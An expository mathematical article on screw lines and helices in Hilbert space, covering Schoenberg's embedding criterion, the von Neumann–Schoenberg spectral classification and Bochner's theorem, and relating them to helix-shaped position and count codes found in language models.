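# Helices and screw lines in Hilbert space, and what they predict about position and count codes in neural networks

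## Curves whose distances depend only on the difference of the parameter

A screw line is a curve on which the distance between two points depends only on the difference of their parameters. If the parameter is time, a point moving along the curve has positions at three and five o'clock that are as far apart as its positions at eight and ten. The thread of a screw has this property, hence the name, and so do a straight line and a circle if the point moves at a steady speed. Around 1940, Andrei Kolmogorov, John von Neumann and Isaac Schoenberg found all curves of this kind, including those that need infinitely many dimensions. Each of these curves combines a straight-line motion with rotations at fixed frequencies. The usual terms come from von Neumann and Schoenberg's *Fourier integrals and metric geometry* (1941).

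Researchers have since found similar curves inside language models. A model that tracks a position in a text, a year or a number represents it as a vector, and these vectors often trace a coil when plotted in order. If the coil is a screw line, the classification tightly restricts its shape.

### Vectors, chords and kernels

A vector is a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) it is 12 + 12 = 24. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so u has squared length 9 + 16 = 25 and length 5. Two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product is zero, as with (3, 4) and (−4, 3). Among vectors of equal length, a larger inner product means a smaller angle, so people use it to measure similarity.

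The chord from u to v is v − u = (1, −1), and its length is √2. Inner products alone also give the squared distance, 25 + 25 − 2·24 = 2.

A Hilbert space has lengths and angles that work as they do in ordinary geometry, including Pythagoras's theorem, but it can have infinitely many dimensions. The standard example is the space of infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. The list (1, 1/2, 1/4, …) belongs to it, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and its length is about 1.15. The list (1, 1, 1, …) does not, because its length would be infinite. A Hilbert space must also be complete, which means that any sequence of vectors that crowd ever closer together has a limit in the space.

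Now let x(t) be a curve, one vector for each value of t. Its kernel is the function K(s, t) that gives the inner product of x(s) and x(t), and a table of its values at finitely many parameters is a Gram matrix. The kernel determines the chords through the formula from the small example:

‖x(s) − x(t)‖² = K(s, s) + K(t, t) − 2K(s, t),

where the double bars stand for length.

### The definition, and some curves that fail it

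A screw line is a continuous curve x(t) in Hilbert space, defined for all real t, for which the distance ‖x(t) − x(s)‖ depends only on t − s. Its screw function is F(t) = ‖x(t) − x(0)‖, so the distance between x(t) and x(s) is F(t − s).

Most curves do not have this property. On the parabola (t, t²), the points at t = 0 and t = 1 are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, while those at t = 1 and t = 2 are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart, although the parameter difference is 1 in both cases. Like a circle, the ellipse (2 cos t, sin t) is a smooth closed loop made of one sine and one cosine, but it also fails. The points at t = 0 and t = π are 4 apart, while those at t = π/2 and t = 3π/2 are only 2 apart. A plot that looks right is therefore not enough to show that a curve has the property.

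The definition has to require continuity. Tingley (1985), in *Metric Transformations of the Real Line*, also classified the discontinuous cases in finitely many dimensions. These include functions f with f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t) that take every real value on every interval, however short. The distance |f(s) − f(t)| still depends only on the difference of s and t, but the result is not a curve in the usual sense.

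The term "screw function" has several definitions. Kreyssig (2010), in *An Introduction to Harmonic Manifolds and the Lichnerowicz Conjecture*, uses it for the squared distance F². The school of the Soviet mathematician Mark Krein uses it for −F²/2, and Suzuki (2026) follows them in *Analytic Theories Around the Simplest Screw*. From here on, "screw function" means the distance F.

### The line, the circle and the helix

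A straight line traversed at speed 1 has F(t) = |t| and kernel K(s, t) = st. The points 1 and 2 are 1 apart, as are the points 11 and 12, but the first pair has inner product 2 and the second has 132. A kernel that depends only on the difference of the parameters always yields a distance that does too. Kar and Karnick (2013), in *On Translation Invariant Kernels and Screw Functions*, use the ordinary inner product to show that the converse is false.

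The unit circle, x(t) = (cos t, sin t), has the kernel cos s cos t + sin s sin t = cos(t − s). Each vector has length 1, so the squared chord is 2(1 − cos(t − s)), and

F(t) = 2|sin(t/2)|.

Here the kernel depends only on the difference t − s, but only because the circle is centred at the origin. If the centre moves to (3, 0), the kernel becomes 9 + 3 cos s + 3 cos t + cos(t − s), while the distances between points stay the same. Anyone working with measured vectors therefore has to compare distances, or subtract the average vector before computing the kernel.

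On the circle F(2π) = 0, because the point has come back to where it started. Any screw line that returns to an earlier point must repeat its whole motion. If x(a) = x(b) for two different parameters, then F(b − a) = 0, so every point of the curve coincides with the one b − a further on. A figure of eight is therefore impossible at any speed, because it crosses itself without repeating from the crossing. A circle of radius A on which the angle grows as wt has frequency w and period 2π/w, and the squared chord between its points at parameters 0 and t is 2A²(1 − cos wt).

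The helix (cos t, sin t, t) puts the two motions together. Its first two coordinates run round the circle while the third climbs steadily, and since the climb is perpendicular to the circle, Pythagoras adds the squared distances:

F(t)² = 2(1 − cos t) + t².

Suzuki calls this curve the simplest screw. Tingley notes that the addition works for any number of screw lines in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so one can use it to build new examples. *A panorama of positivity* (Belton, Guillot and colleagues, 2018) gives F(t) = √(t² + sin² t). This curve is a thinner helix that turns twice as fast, because sin² t equals (1 − cos 2t)/2, the squared chord of a circle of radius 1/2 with frequency 2.

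### Chords are not lengths along the curve

F measures the straight-line distance between two points on the curve. The path along the curve is usually longer. On the unit circle, the path between points whose parameters differ by t has length t. On the helix, the velocity (−sin t, cos t, 1) always has length √2, so the path has length √2·t.

| Parameter difference t | Chord of the circle | Chord of the helix | Length along the helix |
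|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.959 | 1.385 | 1.414 |
| π | 2 | 3.724 | 4.443 |
| 2π | 0 | 6.283 | 8.886 |
| 3π | 2 | 9.635 | 13.329 |

For small differences the chord and the path nearly agree. After a full turn the helix has travelled 8.886 and got only 6.283 away.

Length along the curve would make a poor definition because it hardly distinguishes one curve from another. If a point travels along a parabola at constant speed, equal differences of parameter correspond to equal lengths of path, but the chords, which contain the information about shape, still differ in length from place to place.

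### An exact copy of the line

Mathematicians describe a screw line as an isometric embedding of the real line. This phrase can mislead because a helix is not straight. The distance between s and t on the line is not the usual |t − s| but F(|t − s|), where F is the screw function of the helix. For example, 0 and π are 3.724 apart instead of 3.142. The helix reproduces all these distances exactly. For the circle, numbers that differ by 2π are at distance 0, so they map to the same point and the line wraps round.

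The distances also fix the curve completely, up to where it sits and which way it faces. Take two chords that start at the same point x(r). Their inner product follows from the three distances among the points:

⟨x(t) − x(r), x(s) − x(r)⟩ = ½[F(t − r)² + F(s − r)² − F(t − s)²].

On the helix with r = 0, t = π/2 and s = π, the chords are (−1, 1, π/2) and (−2, 0, π), and their inner product is 2 + π²/2 ≈ 6.935. The formula gives half of 4.467 + 13.870 − 4.467, which is also 6.935. Every term on the right of the formula depends only on differences of the parameter, so shifting r, s and t by the same amount changes neither the lengths of the chords nor the angles between them. Suzuki takes this property as the definition. In a real Hilbert space it is equivalent to the definition by distances alone, though it looks stronger.

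Kreyssig uses the formula to show that two screw lines with the same F are congruent. One picks enough chords of the first curve to span its space and converts them into perpendicular axes by a fixed procedure that uses only their inner products. The coordinates of every other point on the curve along these axes also depend only on inner products, and hence only on F. The same procedure applied to the corresponding chords of the second curve gives the same coordinates, so the rigid motion that matches the axes carries one curve onto the other.

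### Why ask this about a neural network

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each, usually of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something and adds it to that vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step as

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output,

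where attention draws on the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the token's own vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is an activation vector. If the network keeps a count from one token to the next, the count has to be somewhere in these numbers, mixed with everything else the network holds about the text.

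In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of the characters since the last line break. To isolate the count code, they averaged the activation vectors of all tokens with the same count, which gave one mean vector for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 vectors are the count code. They are points on a curve in a space with too many dimensions to plot directly.

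Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation in a set of vectors each captures. For one full turn of the helix above, the first captures about 84 per cent of the variation, the second 12 and the third 4. The first is mostly the climb with some of the sine mixed in, so principal components need not line up with the motions that make up the curve. Over ten turns the climb accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variation, and a plot of the leading component alone would look like a straight line. Being able to read the value off linearly doesn't show that the curve is straight either, since the third coordinate of the coiled helix is exactly t.

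Several papers report helix-like curves in neural networks. GPT-2 learns one vector for each position in the text, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) credits Scherlis (2022) and Yedidia (2023) with observing that these vectors form a sort of helix. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) reports a continuous, curving position component in several transformers, with sinusoidal patterns that were learned in training rather than built in. For whole numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark fit what they call a generalized helix, which combines a line with several circles.

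A curve can resemble a screw line without being one, as the ellipse showed. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fit allows any linear combination of the line and the circles, but the fitted curve is a screw line only if all the directions are perpendicular and the cosine and sine directions within each circle have equal length. They found the directions mostly perpendicular, which is part of this requirement.

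There is reason to expect distances in a network to depend only on the difference of the parameter, at least approximately. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends almost entirely on the interval between them, which they call translation symmetry. If a network's inner products have the same symmetry, then so do the distances, by the argument of Kar and Karnick, and the vectors lie on a screw line.

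We can then work out exactly which frequencies such a curve contains and how many dimensions it needs. The straight line has no rotation and needs one dimension; the circle has frequency 1 and needs two; the helix has the same frequency and needs a third dimension for the climb. In a code for numbers, a rotation with period 10 puts 7 and 17 at the same angle, so the frequencies affect which values a network can easily tell apart. The number of dimensions determines how much of the residual stream the code takes up. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single dimension is not expressive enough for a count and that a separate dimension for every value would be wasteful, which leaves a wide range of possible dimensions in between.

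## Which distance functions can be realised in Hilbert space

Every screw line has a screw function F, but many plausible distance functions belong to no screw line. For example, let the distance between two months be the smallest number of steps between them round the calendar. No vectors have these distances, in any number of dimensions. January and July are 6 apart, and April is 3 from each, so April would have to be the midpoint of the segment between them. October is also 3 from each, so it would have to be the same midpoint, but April and October are 6 apart.

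These distances depend only on the difference between the months, and they obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third month is never shorter than the direct route. However, these properties don't guarantee that the distances can be realised in Hilbert space.

### Schoenberg's criterion

The Viennese mathematician Karl Menger worked out in 1928 which sets of distances fit into Hilbert space. His answer used matrices built from the distances. Maurice Fréchet reformulated it slightly, and Schoenberg, as Belton and colleagues recount, put it in a simple form in 1935. The version that most people now use is the one in *On the Structure of Isometrically Embeddable Metric Spaces* (2018). If D_ij is the distance wanted between points i and j, then vectors with exactly these distances exist if and only if

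Σ c_i c_j D_ij² ≤ 0 for all real weights c_i with Σ c_i = 0,

whichever finite set of the points one picks. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so each pair of different points counts twice.

If January, April, July and October have weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, the four neighbouring pairs contribute −9 each and the two opposite pairs contribute +36 each. The total is 36, or 72 if each pair is counted in both orders. Because the sum is positive, the distances between months cannot be realised in Hilbert space. *Characterizing metric-space-valued processes* (2026) gives two other examples that cannot be realised there: spheres, with distance measured along the surface, and hyperbolic spaces.

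One half of the criterion takes a single line. If vectors x_i with the right distances exist, then expanding the squares gives

Σ c_i c_j ‖x_i − x_j‖² = −2‖Σ c_i x_i‖².

The terms in ‖x_i‖² and ‖x_j‖² vanish because each is multiplied by Σ c_i = 0. The right-hand side cannot be positive because squared lengths are never negative. In the example, January − April + July − October would have a squared length of −36.

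### From distances to vectors

The other half has to produce vectors when all we have is F. Put the point with parameter 0 at the origin. The formula for the inner product of two chords then leaves only one possible kernel:

K(t, s) = ½[F(t)² + F(s)² − F(t − s)²].

A kernel is positive if Σ c_i c_j K(t_i, t_j) is never negative, for any weights at all. To connect this with the criterion, take arbitrary weights c_1, …, c_n at the parameters t_1, …, t_n and add the parameter 0 with weight −(c_1 + … + c_n). The longer list sums to zero, and multiplying out gives

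Σ c_i c_j F(t_i − t_j)² = −2 Σ c_i c_j K(t_i, t_j),

where the left side includes the added point and the right side does not. So F passes the criterion exactly when K is positive. Schoenberg's 1935 theorem was about K, or rather 2K, and Khare (2025), in *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers*, calls the step from distances to inner products "the illuminating calculation".

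A positive kernel yields the vectors by completing the square, which is in essence the proof that Gutev (2026), in *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions*, gives. Suppose three points should all be 1 apart, and put one of them at the origin. For the other two, K is 1 on the diagonal and ½ off it, and

c_1² + c_1c_2 + c_2² = (c_1 + ½c_2)² + (½√3·c_2)².

The coefficients of c_1 in the two brackets are (1, 0) and those of c_2 are (½, ½√3), which are the other two corners of an equilateral triangle. If K were not positive, one of the squares would have a minus sign, which no real coordinate can produce. The number of squares is the smallest number of dimensions needed.

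A curve has infinitely many points, so the construction needs one more step. We start with all finite combinations Σ c_i x(t_i), treated as formal expressions, and use K to define their inner products. We count two expressions as the same vector if their difference has length zero, then add the missing limits. In the resulting Hilbert space, ‖x(t) − x(s)‖² = K(t, t) + K(s, s) − 2K(t, s) = F(t − s)², as required. If F is continuous at 0, the curve is continuous everywhere, because nearby parameters give small distances.

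Often one can read the coordinates off directly. For the helix, F(t)² = 2(1 − cos t) + t², and Suzuki splits the resulting kernel into three products:

K(t, s) = (cos t − 1)(cos s − 1) + sin t sin s + ts.

Each product is a function of t times the same function of s, so the vector is (cos t − 1, sin t, t). As t varies, this vector traces the original helix, shifted to start at the origin.

A finite table of distances can be tested without trying all possible weights. We square the distances, subtract from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. The distances can be realised in Hilbert space exactly when the resulting matrix has no negative eigenvalues. It is then the Gram matrix of the vectors measured from their average, and its eigenvalues are the sums of squares along the principal components.

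The distances between a network's activation vectors always pass this test, because the vectors already lie in a Euclidean space with several thousand dimensions. The criterion does restrict which function F one can propose as the ideal that a code approximates.

### The same F gives the same curve

Kreyssig's proof that F determines a screw line up to a rigid motion is shorter with the kernel and needs no axes. Let x and y be two curves with the same F, shifted so that both pass through the origin at parameter 0. The map that sends every combination Σ c_i x(t_i) to Σ c_i y(t_i) preserves length, because both combinations have squared length Σ c_i c_j K(t_i, t_j). It is therefore a rotation or a reflection, and it carries x onto y.

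The helices (cos t, sin t, t) and (cos t, −sin t, t) are mirror images, one right-handed and one left-handed, with the same F, so distances don't determine a curve's handedness. They also don't determine which directions of the residual stream a network uses for its code. Two networks could use entirely different directions and still have the same curve.

### Testing powers of the parameter difference

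We can try the criterion on the functions F(t) = |t|^p. For the parameters 0, 1, 2 with weights 1, −2, 1, the sum is 2F(2)² − 8F(1)² = 2·4^p − 8.

| p | F(1) | F(2) | Sum for weights 1, −2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.414 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.682 | −2.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.144 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.828 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 24 |

All powers above 1 fail. The triangle inequality also rules them out, since the distance from 0 to 2 would be 2^p, which is greater than the total distance of 2 by way of 1. The zero at p = 1 occurs because x(0) − 2x(1) + x(2) = 0 on a straight line.

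A negative entry alone does not show that the criterion holds, because other points or weights might still give a positive sum. When p is between 0 and 1, no choice of points and weights does. *Characterizing metric-space-valued processes* includes the general rule that if a squared distance depends only on the difference and satisfies the criterion, so does any power of it between 0 and 1. Since t² satisfies the criterion, so does (t²)^p = |t|^(2p), which is the square of |t|^p.

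The reason goes back to Schoenberg (1938), in *Metric spaces and positive definite functions*. If D is a distance in Hilbert space, the Gaussian kernel exp(−uD²) is positive for every u > 0. To see this, write

exp(−u‖x − y‖²) = exp(−u‖x‖²) · exp(−u‖y‖²) · exp(2u⟨x, y⟩).

The last factor is a power series in the inner product with positive coefficients. Issai Schur had proved in 1911 that multiplying two positive matrices entry by entry gives another positive matrix, so every term of the series is positive. The first two factors only rescale the weights. With weights that sum to zero, the constant 1 contributes nothing, so 1 − exp(−uD²) passes the criterion in the role of a squared distance. Finally, for 0 < p < 1, the power (D²)^p is a mixture of these functions over all u with positive weights:

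(D²)^p = C ∫₀^∞ (1 − exp(−uD²)) u^(−1−p) du, with C > 0.

At p = 0, any two different parameters are at distance 1. Mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length have this property, but they do not form a continuous curve.

### Straight nearby and flat far away

For three points the triangle inequality is enough, because one can always draw the triangle. A distance that obeys the inequality and still fails must therefore fail on four points or more. The months did, and so does a simpler function on the whole line,

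F(t) = min(|t|, 1),

which grows like an ordinary ruler up to 1 and then stays there. Gutev has a quick way to confirm the triangle inequality for functions like this. The ratio F(t)/t is 1 up to t = 1 and 1/t afterwards, so it never increases. Hence

F(s + t) = s·F(s + t)/(s + t) + t·F(s + t)/(s + t) ≤ F(s) + F(t).

Now take the parameters 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with weights 1, −3, 3, −1.

| Pairs | Squared distance | Sum of weight products | Contribution |
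|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 apart (three pairs) | 0.25 | −15 | −3.75 |
| 1 apart (two pairs) | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 apart (one pair) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The total is positive (1.25, or 2.5 if each pair is counted twice), so the function fails. It also fails the eigenvalue test, because one of the four eigenvalues (about 0.73, 0.31, 0 and −0.11) is negative. If the points lay on a straight line, the last squared distance would be 2.25 instead of 1, and the total would be zero.

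The failure is easier to see geometrically. The points at 0 and 1 are 1 apart, and the point at 0.5 is half a unit from each, so it is their midpoint. Likewise, the point at 1 is the midpoint of those at 0.5 and 1.5. All four points therefore lie on one line, and the outer two are 1.5 apart, not 1 as required. More generally, if F(t) = v|t| for all |t| up to some small length, every piece of the curve of that length is a straight segment. Neighbouring pieces overlap, so they all lie on the same line, and F(t) = v|t| for every t.

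The Pythagorean formula for distance is what rules these distances out. Fréchet had shown in 1910 that any n + 1 points with a valid distance fit into n dimensions if the distance between two vectors is the largest difference between matching coordinates. Under that rule, the points (0, ½), (½, 0), (1, ½) and (1, 1) in the plane have exactly the distances just ruled out.

This rules out a code that might be useful in a neural network. No exact screw line can place nearby counts exactly as far apart as on a ruler, which would make small differences easy to read, and also place all distant counts equally far apart, which would keep the vectors a reasonable size. This is true even if the code only represents whole numbers, because if F(2) = 2F(1), then every three consecutive counts lie on a straight line, and so the whole code does too.

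This conclusion depends on the distances being exactly those of a straight line. Suppose neighbouring counts are 1 apart and counts two steps apart are 1.99 apart, half a per cent less than on a straight line. These distances also fit a circle about 10 units across, which closes after about 31 steps. A measurement of local distances could easily miss such a small shortfall, so local straightness in a plot is weak evidence about the code as a whole.

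There is also a smooth substitute for min(|t|, 1). The Gaussian kernel ½exp(−(t − s)²) is positive and gives F(t) = √(1 − exp(−t²)), which is 0.0998 at t = 0.1, 0.470 at 0.5, 0.795 at 1 and 0.946 at 1.5. F grows like |t| near 0 and levels off at 1, but it curves everywhere in between.

The squared distance can still have the sharp corner. Functions whose square has a finite integral also form a Hilbert space, with the integral of the product as inner product. Let x(t) be the function that equals 1 between t and t + 1 and 0 elsewhere. The functions x(t) and x(s) differ on a total length of 2 min(|t − s|, 1), which is their squared distance. Dividing the vectors by √2 gives F(t)² = min(|t|, 1). Near zero, F grows like √|t|, so the curve is nowhere straight.

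### Invariant distances and invariant inner products

For the off-centre circle, moving the origin to the centre makes the inner product of the points at t and s depend only on t − s, but no choice of origin does this for the straight line.

The two cases differ in whether the curve is bounded. If ⟨x(s), x(t)⟩ depends only on t − s, setting s = t shows that all the vectors have the same length R, so they lie on a sphere and no chord is longer than 2R. A curve that gets arbitrarily far from its starting point, such as the line or the helix, therefore cannot have an invariant inner product for any choice of origin.

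Conversely, every bounded screw line has such an origin. Among the balls that contain the curve there is exactly one smallest. The shifted curve x(t + u) has the same F as x(t), so a rigid motion carries each point x(t) to x(t + u). This motion maps the curve onto itself, and so it must leave the centre of the smallest ball in place. All the points x(t) are then equally far from that centre. Call this distance R and put the origin there, and the kernel becomes

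⟨x(s), x(t)⟩ = R² − ½F(t − s)²,

which depends only on the difference. Bochner's theorem describes all kernels of this kind through their frequencies. Kar and Karnick derive it from von Neumann and Schoenberg's classification and point out that the reverse derivation is impossible, since the classification also covers the unbounded curves.

In measured data, it is easy to look for invariant inner products and miss invariant distances. Codes are often shown as a table of inner products between the vectors for all pairs of values, where invariance would appear as equal entries along each diagonal. Suppose a network stored the counts from 1 to 150 as points spaced one unit apart on a straight line. After subtracting the average, 75.5, the inner product of counts 1 and 2 is (−74.5)·(−73.5) ≈ 5476, while that of counts 75 and 76, on the same diagonal, is −0.25. The squared distance is exactly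 1 for both pairs.

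## Which frequencies a screw line contains

A circle has an invariant inner product about its centre, and a straight line has none about any origin, but one formula describes the distances on both. Von Neumann and Schoenberg proved in 1941 that a function F ≥ 0 is a screw function if and only if

F(t)² = ∫₀^∞ sin²(tu)/u² dγ(u),

where γ is a non-decreasing function and ∫₁^∞ u⁻² dγ(u) is finite.

Here γ(u) is the total weight at all values up to u. If γ is constant except for jumps of size g at u₁ and h at u₂, the integral is the sum g·sin²(tu₁)/u₁² + h·sin²(tu₂)/u₂². If γ rises smoothly, the integral is an ordinary one with density γ′(u). At u = 0 the fraction sin²(tu)/u² takes its limiting value, t². F determines γ up to an added constant.

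### Each weight is a squared speed

Because sin²(tu) = ½(1 − cos 2tu), a jump of size g at some u > 0 contributes

g·sin²(tu)/u² = 2(g/w²)(1 − cos wt), with w = 2u.

The squared chord of a circle of radius A and frequency w is 2A²(1 − cos wt), so the jump contributes a circle of radius A = √g/w. A point on this circle moves at speed Aw = √g. A jump of size g at u = 0 contributes gt², the squared distance covered by moving in a straight line at speed √g. In both cases, g is the squared speed. The line and the circles lie in perpendicular directions, so their squared speeds add up to the squared speed of the whole curve.

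For the helix (cos t, sin t, t),

F(t)² = t² + 2(1 − cos t) = t² + sin²(t/2)/(1/2)²,

so γ has a jump of size 1 at u = 0 and another of size 1 at u = 1/2. The total is 2, which agrees with the helix's speed of √2. The thinner helix with F(t) = √(t² + sin² t) has jumps of size 1 at u = 0 and u = 1. Its speed is again √2.

The frequency w is twice u, which is easy to overlook. A circle with period 10 has frequency w = 0.628 and appears in γ at u = 0.314. Mistaking u for the frequency would give a period of 20.

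### Building the curve

The spectral measure is the same information arranged by frequency, with the weight of each circle placed at w instead of u. From it we can write the curve down. For each frequency w, take the pair of coordinates

((cos wt − 1)/w, sin(wt)/w).

If there are finitely many frequencies, multiply each pair by √g and list the results one after another. If the frequencies are spread continuously, x(t) is a function of w, and its squared length is the integral of the squared coordinates against the weights:

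∫ [(cos wt − 1)² + sin² wt]/w² dγ = ∫ 2(1 − cos wt)/w² dγ = F(t)².

The −1 makes the curve start at the origin. It also keeps the first coordinate finite as w goes to 0, whereas cos(wt)/w alone would grow without limit. The pair then tends to (0, t), which is the straight-line drift and uses one dimension instead of two.

Suzuki writes the pair as one complex number, (e^{iwt} − 1)/w. This form makes it easy to see that the curve is a screw line. The chord from x(s) to x(s + t) has the coordinate e^{iws}(e^{iwt} − 1)/w, and the factor e^{iws} only rotates the pair, so the chord's length does not depend on s. Suzuki also splits the weight of each circle equally between w and −w. His spectral measure for the helix is therefore 1 at frequency 0 and ½ at each of 1 and −1, while von Neumann and Schoenberg have two jumps of size 1.

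### Speed and size

For small t, the ratio sin²(tu)/(tu)² is close to 1, so if the total weight V is finite, F(t)² is close to t²V and the curve has speed √V. If V is infinite, F(t)/t grows without limit as t shrinks, and no piece of the curve has finite length. The Wiener spiral, whose spectrum is flat, is an example.

As t grows, F(t)/t approaches the square root of the jump at u = 0, because only the drift contributes to the limit. On the helix, F(t)/t approaches √2 as t goes to 0 and 1 as t goes to infinity. It is 1.41 at t = 0.5 and 1.02 at t = 3π.

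The integrability condition constrains fast and slow circles differently. The squared radius of a circle is g/w², so the condition requires the squared radii of the fast circles to have a finite sum. For the slow circles, it requires only that the squared speeds have a finite sum. The squared radii of the slow circles can add up to infinity, because in any fixed time a point covers only a short arc of a huge slow circle.

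The curve is bounded exactly when γ has no jump at 0 and ∫₀^∞ u⁻² dγ(u) is finite. This integral equals 4R², where R² is the sum of the squared radii and R is the distance of every point from the centre. Kar and Karnick quote von Neumann and Schoenberg's result that the limsup of F(t)² as t grows lies between 2R² and 4R². A single circle reaches the upper bound because the moving point keeps returning to the point opposite its start. If the spectrum has a smooth density, the cosine terms in F(t)² cancel at large t and F(t) tends to √2·R. Vectors from the centre to two points far apart along the curve are then almost perpendicular.

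A curve without drift can also move arbitrarily far from its start, by combining ever larger and slower circles. Let γ have density 1 between u = 0 and u = 1 and no weight elsewhere. The total weight is 1, so the point moves at speed 1, but its distance from the start, F(t), grows only like √(πt/2). At t = 100 the point is about 12.5 from its start, whereas moving in a straight line would have taken it to 100.

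### Bochner's theorem

For kernels that depend only on the difference of the parameters there is an older result. Bochner's theorem states that a continuous k gives a positive kernel k(t − s) if and only if

k(t) = ∫₀^∞ cos(wt) dμ(w)

for a spectral measure μ with non-negative weights and a finite total. Kar and Karnick trace its history: Gustav Herglotz proved it for integer parameters in 1911, Salomon Bochner for real ones in 1933, and André Weil for a general class of groups in 1938.

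The weight that μ gives to a frequency w > 0 is the squared radius of the corresponding circle, and the weight that γ gives it is the squared speed around that circle, which is w² times as large. If the centre is the origin, the total of μ is k(0) = R². The theorem covers only bounded curves because this total would be infinite for an unbounded one. The helix, for example, combines motion around a circle with a steady climb that no finite μ can represent.

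Frequency zero also has a different meaning in the two spectra. A weight in μ at w = 0 adds a constant to every inner product and represents a fixed vector common to all the points. For example, the circle (cos t, sin t, 3) has the kernel cos(t − s) + 9, with weight 9 at frequency zero, but the distances between its points are the same as on the unit circle. A large zero-frequency component in a table of inner products between activation vectors may therefore be only an offset. In γ, a weight at zero represents a steady drift.

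### Why there are no other screw lines

Applying Bochner's theorem to the chords of the curve, which have invariant inner products, gives a fairly short proof of von Neumann and Schoenberg's theorem. Kar and Karnick's objection to deriving the theorem from Bochner's applies to the points of an unbounded curve, because their inner products are not invariant.

Fix a step h and let y(t) = x(t + h) − x(t). These chords all have length F(h), and the inner product of y(s) and y(t) is

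½F(t − s + h)² + ½F(t − s − h)² − F(t − s)²,

which depends only on t − s. By Bochner's theorem the chords have a spectral measure μ_h, whose total is F(h)².

Now halve the step. Each chord is the sum of two half-chords, and on a circle of frequency w these half-chords make an angle of wh/2 with each other. The squared length of their sum is 2 + 2 cos(wh/2) = 4 cos²(wh/4) times that of one of them, so the weights of μ_h are 4 cos²(wh/4) times those of μ_{h/2}. Since sin(wh/2) = 2 sin(wh/4) cos(wh/4), the quotient

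dγ = w² dμ_h / (4 sin²(wh/2))

is the same for h, h/2, h/4 and so on. At multiples of 2π/h the sine is zero and the quotient makes no sense, but a smaller step pushes these frequencies further out, so halving eventually gives the weight at every frequency. At w = 0 the quotient is the weight of μ_h divided by h².

Multiplying out and adding up the weights gives

F(h)² = ∫ 4 sin²(wh/2)/w² dγ = ∫ sin²(hu)/u² dγ,

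as the theorem requires. The same argument works for whole multiples of the small steps. These lie arbitrarily close to every real number, so the continuity of the curve extends the formula to all t. The integrability condition follows too. For every u ≥ 1, the average of sin²(tu) over t between 0 and 1 is at least 0.27, so ∫₁^∞ u⁻² dγ(u) is less than four times the average of F(t)² over this interval.

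### The same formula in probability

A random variable is infinitely divisible if, for every n, it has the same distribution as a sum of n independent variables that are all distributed alike. Normal variables have this property, and so do Poisson variables, which count events that occur independently at a fixed average rate. The Lévy–Khinchine formula describes every infinitely divisible variable X through its characteristic function, the average of e^{itX}. If X is symmetric about zero, the formula is

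exp[−½at² − ∫ (1 − cos λt) dν(λ)],

where a ≥ 0 and ν is a list of weights for which ∫ min(1, λ²) dν(λ) is finite. Suzuki points out the match with screw functions. With λ as the frequency, a as the jump of γ at zero and dν = dγ/w², the bracket is −½F(t)², and the two integrability conditions coincide.

The match comes from Schoenberg's result that exp(−cF²) is a positive kernel for every c > 0. By Bochner's theorem, each of these kernels is the characteristic function of some random variable. For every n, the sum of n independent copies of the variable with c = 1/(2n) has the same distribution as the variable with c = ½.

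| Screw line | Random variable X |
|---|---|
| Drift at speed v | A normal part with variance v² |
| Circle of radius A and frequency w | Jumps of +w and −w, equally likely, A² of them on average |
| Speed √V | Variance V |
| Bounded, with radius R | No normal part, and R² jumps on average |

In Suzuki's example, the helix corresponds to a random variable X, the sum of a standard normal variable and the difference of two independent Poisson variables, each with mean ½. The variance of X is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, the square of the helix's speed. Without the normal part, only the circle remains and X is always a whole number, so e^{itX} = 1 at t = 2π, where the circle closes.

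### Distances and spectra of some common kernels

Kar and Karnick list the Gaussian, exponential and Cauchy kernels among the most widely used in machine learning. The band-limited kernel corresponds to functions with no frequency above a fixed limit, here π. In the table, all four kernels have k(0) = 1, so the curves lie on a sphere of radius 1 and F(t)² = 2(1 − k(t)).

| Kernel k(t) | Density of μ at frequency w ≥ 0 | F(0.1) | F(1) | F(1.5) | F(5) | Speed |
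|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−\|t\|) | (2/π)/(1 + w²) | 0.436 | 1.124 | 1.246 | 1.409 | infinite |
| Gaussian, e^(−t²/2) | √(2/π)·e^(−w²/2) | 0.100 | 0.887 | 1.162 | 1.414 | 1 |
| Cauchy, 1/(1 + t²) | e^(−w) | 0.141 | 1.000 | 1.177 | 1.387 | 1.414 |
| Band-limited, sin(πt)/(πt) | 1/π up to w = π, then 0 | 0.181 | 1.414 | 1.557 | 1.414 | 1.814 |

High frequencies determine the short distances. The spectrum of the exponential kernel falls off like 1/w², which cancels the factor w² in the squared speed, so the total over all frequencies is infinite. The distance F(t) for this kernel grows like √(2|t|) near t = 0, and points 0.1 apart in the parameter are 0.436 apart in space. The Gaussian kernel has almost no spectral weight above w = 4, and its curve is smooth.

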